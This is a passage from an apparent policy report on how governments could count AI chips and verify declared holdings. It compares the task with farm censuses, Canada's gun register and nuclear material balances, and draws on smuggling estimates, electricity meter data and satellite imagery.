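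The list missed nearly a third of the smallest farms but hardly any of the largest. As a result, the missing farms were 15.7 percent of all farms but had only 3.0 percent of the land and 4.2 percent of sales. A census of AI chips would probably show the same pattern more strongly. If the large sites in the capture-recapture example had 5,000 chips each and the small ones 50, the two lists would miss 30 percent of the sites but less than 3 percent of the chips. Most of the missing chips would be at the ten large sites, so an agency interested in capacity should look for those sites first.

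NASS corrects its count by weighting each farm that answered. The weight is the chance that the respondent really is a farm, divided by the chance that the census would have captured it. A smallholding with a 95 percent chance of being a farm and a 40 percent chance of being captured would get a weight of about 2.4. NASS then adjusts the weights so that they are whole numbers from 1 to 6 and the totals roughly match outside figures, such as records of cotton ginning and animal slaughter.

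Very large and unusual farms always have a weight of 1, because no other farm can stand in for them. In 2022, NASS put 125,697 records in a "must case" category and accounted for every one by post, telephone or a personal visit. Although the law requires an answer, the overall response rate was 61.0 percent, down from 74.6 percent ten years earlier. An agency that made a chip census compulsory should still expect to follow up with many holders.

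### Canada's gun register

Farmers run businesses, so Canada's attempt to register every gun gives a better idea of how private owners respond to a duty to declare what they keep at home. A 1995 law gave owners until 1 January 2001 to get a licence and until 1 January 2003 to register each gun, including the rifles and shotguns that hunters use.

To measure compliance, the Canadian government had to know how many guns there were. Statistics Canada could not work this out from trade and manufacturing figures, according to a parliamentary answer on openparliament.ca. The government commissioned surveys instead. GPC Research's *Fall 2001 Estimate of Firearms in Canada* multiplied an earlier estimate of 2.46 million owners by 3.22, the average number of guns per owner in new interviews with 3,011 owners. This gave 7.92 million guns.

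Three of the 3,011 owners had unusually large collections, and leaving them out reduced the total by 460,000 guns, to 7.46 million. That difference was larger than the survey's stated margin of error. Critics thought even the higher figure was too low. One told a parliamentary committee that polling in 1998 had found 3.3 million owners, and blamed the later drop on people misunderstanding a question about "functioning" firearms (openparliament.ca). At 3.22 guns each, 3.3 million owners would have had 10.6 million guns.

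The next table compares the registrations in Department of Justice Canada's *Firearm Statistics* with the three totals.

| End of year | Guns registered | If there were 7.46 million | If there were 7.92 million | If there were 10.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 5,829,669 | 78% | 74% | 55% |
| 2003 | 6,818,073 | 91% | 86% | 64% |
| 2004 | 6,984,485 | 94% | 88% | 66% |

So Canadians had registered somewhere between half and four-fifths of their guns by the deadline, and between two-thirds and nearly all of them two years later. The lower figures deserve some weight because the count of 2.46 million owners may be too low. It came from a GPC Research survey in autumn 2000, shortly before the licensing deadline, when people who did not intend to get a licence already had a reason to tell an interviewer that there were no guns in the house. A government that wants a reliable baseline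 for a chip register should run its survey before it announces the register.

The number of registered guns was not quite accurate either. The *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) by the RCMP, Canada's national police force, found that staff had entered some guns more than once under different serial numbers, and that repeated amnesties had led owners to believe they did not have to register. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) reported that when almost 142,000 registered guns changed hands and officials or volunteers checked their details for the first time, they had to correct the make on 12 percent of the certificates and the serial number on 3 percent. In a chip register, one wrong digit in a serial number would hardly affect the national total, but an inspector could not use that number to trace the chip.

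Owners of AI chips might comply less than Canadian gun owners did. The gun owners had seven years' notice and needed a licence to buy ammunition, whereas nobody needs a licence to keep using a GPU. By March 2005, the Canadian programme, including licensing, had cost a net 946 million Canadian dollars, or about 135 dollars for each registered gun.

### Which methods suit AI chips

The largest cloud providers should be must cases, because they own most of the capacity and are few enough for an agency to telephone each one until it answers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census of existing AI chips based on chip makers' records and any government registers. They expect very high coverage to be fairly easy, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-centre chips, but think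 perfect coverage would be very difficult.

Companies, universities and smaller cloud providers with between about 16 and a few thousand chips are the hardest group to count. They are too numerous to pursue individually and too rare for an area sample to find many of them. Merging lists and applying a capture-recapture correction to each size group would probably work best, and the Census Bureau could add a question about AI chips to its existing business surveys as an independent check. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, officials would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 within 100 days. They would finish finding clusters of 16 to 100 only in the second year, and would never register single chips.

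That omission matters little for the agreement's purpose. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and the researchers calculate that a single H100 would need about 32 years to perform that many. Sixteen would need two years and a hundred only 117 days, so missing a cluster of a hundred is more serious.

Gaming GPUs are common enough to count with an ordinary household survey. If one household in ten has a card above a given performance level, a random sample of 10,000 households would find about 1,000 of them and put the national figure at 13 million households, give or take about 800,000. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate of the capacity in people's homes. Many people do not know which card they have, so interviewers would need to tell them where to look, or ask their permission to run a small program that reads the model.

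The same survey would be useless for AI chips in homes. Each household in the sample stands for 13,000 others, so if the sample included the person with 20 H100s in a garage, the estimate would rise by 260,000 H100s. Otherwise, the estimate would probably be zero. The three Canadian gun collectors caused a mild version of this problem. The agency could reduce the problem by looking for such people through dealers' records and counting them separately.

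Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs from registration, as long as they stopped any one buyer from stockpiling them. They suggest randomly asking distributors for documents showing that a sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. This would test for stockpiling without requiring millions of people to register.

An export inspector could not learn where to go from any of these estimates. In the capture-recapture example, the agency estimates that about 440 small sites are missing from both lists, but it has no names or addresses for them. The household survey finds 1,000 homes with powerful gaming cards but does not locate the other 13 million. If the agency had promised to use the answers only for statistics, it could not give inspectors even the addresses it had.

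Random inspections do not solve this either, because inspectors can choose only from buyers they know about. Even a smuggler on their list, with a single warehouse, would probably escape. If inspectors visit one in 50 known chip buyers each year, that smuggler has a 98 percent chance of avoiding them in any year and a 67 percent chance of avoiding them for 20 years. They would be much more likely to detect a widespread practice, since the chance of visiting at least one of 100 dishonest buyers in a year is 87 percent.

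## Checking declared holdings against chip supply, electricity and satellite images

A company that answers a chip survey can still give the wrong number. It may use the wrong unit, as European operators probably did when they reported their power. It may forget a subsidiary's warehouse. Or it may have sold 500 chips to a smuggler and report that it still has them. An agency that only reads the forms will often miss all three, so it needs evidence from outside the company.

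### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors have compared declarations with supply for decades. They start with the plutonium a plant had at its last stocktaking, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what the plant has now. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". EIA draws up a similar balance for crude oil and publishes the difference as an "adjustment".

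For the AI chips in one country, the calculation is

*U* = (*S* + *P* + *I* − *E* − *R*) − *D*

where *S* is the opening stock, *P* is domestic production, *I* is imports, *E* is exports, *R* is retirements (chips that holders have scrapped), *D* is the total that holders declare, and *U* is the unexplained remainder.

Suppose a country starts the year with 10 million chips. It makes 1 million, imports 5 million, exports 1 million and scraps 500,000, so it should end the year with 14.5 million. If holders declare 14.1 million, 400,000 chips are unexplained.

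How worrying the 400,000 missing chips are depends on the errors in the other figures. Suppose the opening stock could be wrong by 500,000, production and imports together by 300,000, exports by 100,000 and retirements by 200,000. If these errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined error of about 620,000. Poor records could therefore explain all the missing chips. But with the same error, somebody could be hiding half a million chips even if the remainder were zero.

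A 5 percent error in a count of 14.5 million chips is 725,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024 was Colossus 1, with the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. If the missing chips were H100s, they would fill seven sites of that size.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. A plant that dissolves plutonium in acid has to measure it, and every measurement has some error. If a plant handled 8 tonnes a year and measured it to within 1 percent, it could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount international inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers. An agency with the legal power to get manufacturers' sales records could compare them with holders' lists and identify each of the 400,000 missing chips by its serial number and last recorded buyer. The remaining errors would come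 from paperwork, such as a shipment that left the seller in December and reached the buyer in January.

The balance cannot detect a company that declares chips it has secretly sold, because its declaration will still match its supplier's records. Detecting this requires a physical inspection, but inspectors need to check only a sample. Suppose a company declares 20,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who picks 100 serial numbers at random from the company's list and asks to see those chips has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

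### How many chips there are

The opening stock is the hardest figure to obtain, and the best public estimates of it come from Epoch AI. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's chips made up about half of that number but over 66 percent of the computing capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

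Most of these numbers are estimated from revenue. Nvidia publishes its revenue but does not regularly publish how many chips it sells. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it earned $102.3 billion from computing products, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. That would be 3.4 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 4.1 million at $25,000. To narrow the uncertainty, Epoch AI uses what Nvidia tells investors to split each quarter's revenue among chip models, then checks the results against shipment totals that Nvidia has occasionally disclosed.

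Even so, most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper end about twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has little direct evidence. According to its *Changelog*, it also found in April 2026 that it had overstated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category.

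A government would have to adjust these estimates before using them in a balance, because they include scrapped chips and omit smaller manufacturers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that the headline figures exclude unsold stock held by Nvidia and others.

The delay between a chip's delivery and its first use also matters, because the stock of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, which at a steady rate is about 32 percent a quarter. A stock of 20 million at the end of December would therefore have been about 15 million at the end of September. If chips took three months to go from delivery to use, almost 5 million of the 20 million would not yet have been running. An agency that compared sales up to 31 December with the chips working on that day would find this gap even if no one had hidden any chips.

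The estimates also go out of date quickly. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of everything the five designers had shipped by the end of 2025.

A national balance also depends on where the chips are, which Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not show. In October 2026 the group separately estimated, from customs and production records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If the same share applied to the stock at the end of 2025, about 14 million H100-equivalents would have been in the United States.

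### Smuggled chips

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips, shows how a single company's imports can be compared with the chips found at its sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia's inspectors catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000, or 37 percent, is far more than a clerical error would normally explain. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

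Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He blamed a complicated supply chain and attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after it blocked some inspections.

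Senator Warren did not accept Huang's earlier claim to have counted every Megaspeed chip, saying that some were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts with known cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from one indictment, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The prosecutors explicitly state that $510 million worth reached China.

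Epoch AI estimates total chip smuggling from known cases by guessing what share is detected. Its central guess is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 400,000 at 25 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent.

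The second method multiplies rough estimates of the number of dealers in China and the number of chips each one sells. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's dealer method gives a median of 700,000 and its diversion method gives 530,000. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because some of the same cases appear in the evidence for both. Epoch AI's dealer model and the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 also both build on CNAS's work, so the three groups' figures are not independent.

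Customs records provide a better check, because two governments record the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, since a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials but has much less to fear from Chinese ones. Part of the gap may also come from different recording rules. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a Malaysian-made server sold through Singapore could appear in China's import figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's export figures for China.

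Searching documents for named chips finds much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

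Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3 percent of the world's total but roughly a third of China's. Leaving out smuggling would therefore hardly change a worldwide comparison of declared holdings with chip supply, but it would make the same comparison for China badly wrong.

### What an electricity meter can show

Ireland's Central Statistics Office measures data centres' electricity use without relying on operators to fill in a form. It gets data from the company that runs the electricity network, identifies the meters that serve data centres, and adds up their readings. Data centres used 5 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024. The total misses electricity that a site generates for itself.

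The Irish figures cover all data centres, not only those that train AI models. Even if an agency knew, for example, that the servers at a site draw an average of 100 megawatts, excluding cooling, it would need several further assumptions to estimate the number of chips there.

| What the site contains | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| H100s at full power | 78,000 |
| H100s averaging 60 percent of full power | 131,000 |
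| H100s at full power on half the electricity, ordinary servers on the rest | 39,000 |
| B200s at full power | 136,000 |

Electricity meter readings can reveal that a provider has declared far fewer chips than it has. If a site draws about 100 megawatts and its provider declares 2,000 H100s, which need about 2.6 megawatts, the provider would have to explain what is using the other 97. Meter readings are much less useful for finding missing chips, because a company that sold a tenth of its H100s could run the others harder, and its electricity bill might not change.

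New chips also weaken the link between power and compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one of Google's sites in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects that it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would then be about 4.5 times as large, but power only 1.7 times, so an official who assumed that the two grew in proportion would undercount the site's compute by more than 500,000 H100-equivalents.

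### What satellite images can show

Large data centres are hard to hide from above because they have to get rid of so much heat. A site with billions of dollars of chips needs massive chillers, which Epoch AI uses to estimate capacity. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, looks for building permits and company statements, and then uses models to estimate power and compute.

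By September 2026 this work covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is impressive for a research group with no power to demand records, but it leaves out more than half of the compute. Coverage is worse in China. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' AI clusters, they treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because information was so limited.

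Satellite images can show that a building exists, when its cooling equipment arrived and roughly how much heat that equipment can remove, but not which chips are inside. Epoch AI infers the chip models at Omaha partly from which chips were available at the time, and describes its identification of the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". If the operator replaced old chips with new ones that needed no extra cooling, the roof would look the same. Images would also not reveal the drug-design company's 256 chips, because they share a colocation building with other customers' servers.

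Satellite images are therefore most useful for checking a list of large sites. If an agency found a new building with 100 megawatts of cooling and no matching declaration, it could ask the owner what was inside. A government trying to deceive foreign inspectors could make its chips harder to find by putting them in an existing factory that already had cooling towers. Scher and Thiergart expect covert data centres to be difficult to detect, and would rather track chips from the chip factory than search for buildings. They also point out that developers may learn to train one model across many smaller sites, none of which would stand out in a satellite image.

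### How complete could a count be?

Aarne and Petrie think very high coverage would be fairly easy because ownership is concentrated. If the five largest American companies declared everything and the rest of the world declared nothing, a census would cover 71 percent of compute. To reach 95 percent, it would have to count another 24 percentage points, or about 83 percent of everything the five do not own. That looks achievable if most of that remainder belongs to specialist cloud providers with published accounts, but it is still demanding, given that only 61 percent of American farmers answered a compulsory census.

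Aarne and Petrie are designing a system of secure chips for international agreements. The threats they list include secretly made chips, chips diverted to a secret data centre, and falsified verification. They want intelligence agencies to search for violations alongside the official register, as the agencies do for nuclear weapons. They expect small amounts of unregistered compute to remain available, but think this would probably not prevent control of the most powerful models, which need far more.

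Barnett is less comfortable with a small percentage of missing chips, because their absolute number could be enough for a large training run. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 95 percent coverage leaves 1 million uncounted. Working together, 1 million H100s could reach the draft international agreement's training limit of 10^24 operations in about 17 minutes. The missing chips would be much less dangerous if they were scattered among thousands of universities and small firms, but the percentage doesn't measure how concentrated they are.

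Governments are also the chip holders most able to defeat a count. Barnett expects that some might stockpile chips before an agreement took effect, or refuse to include those in military data centres. A government that controls its own customs service can falsify its import figures, although other countries' export records may expose it, as the Malaysian figures suggest. Domestically made chips leave no foreign record, so for China, outsiders would have to estimate the output of the factories that make Huawei's chips. Any error in that estimate would change the unexplained remainder by the same amount.

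A domestic census has a milder version of this problem. If American defence and intelligence agencies hold AI chips at classified sites, those chips will appear in Nvidia's sales but not in the declarations. Officials with security clearance could subtract their total before anyone investigated any remaining gap as possible smuggling. The published balance would then depend on a number that nobody outside the government could check.
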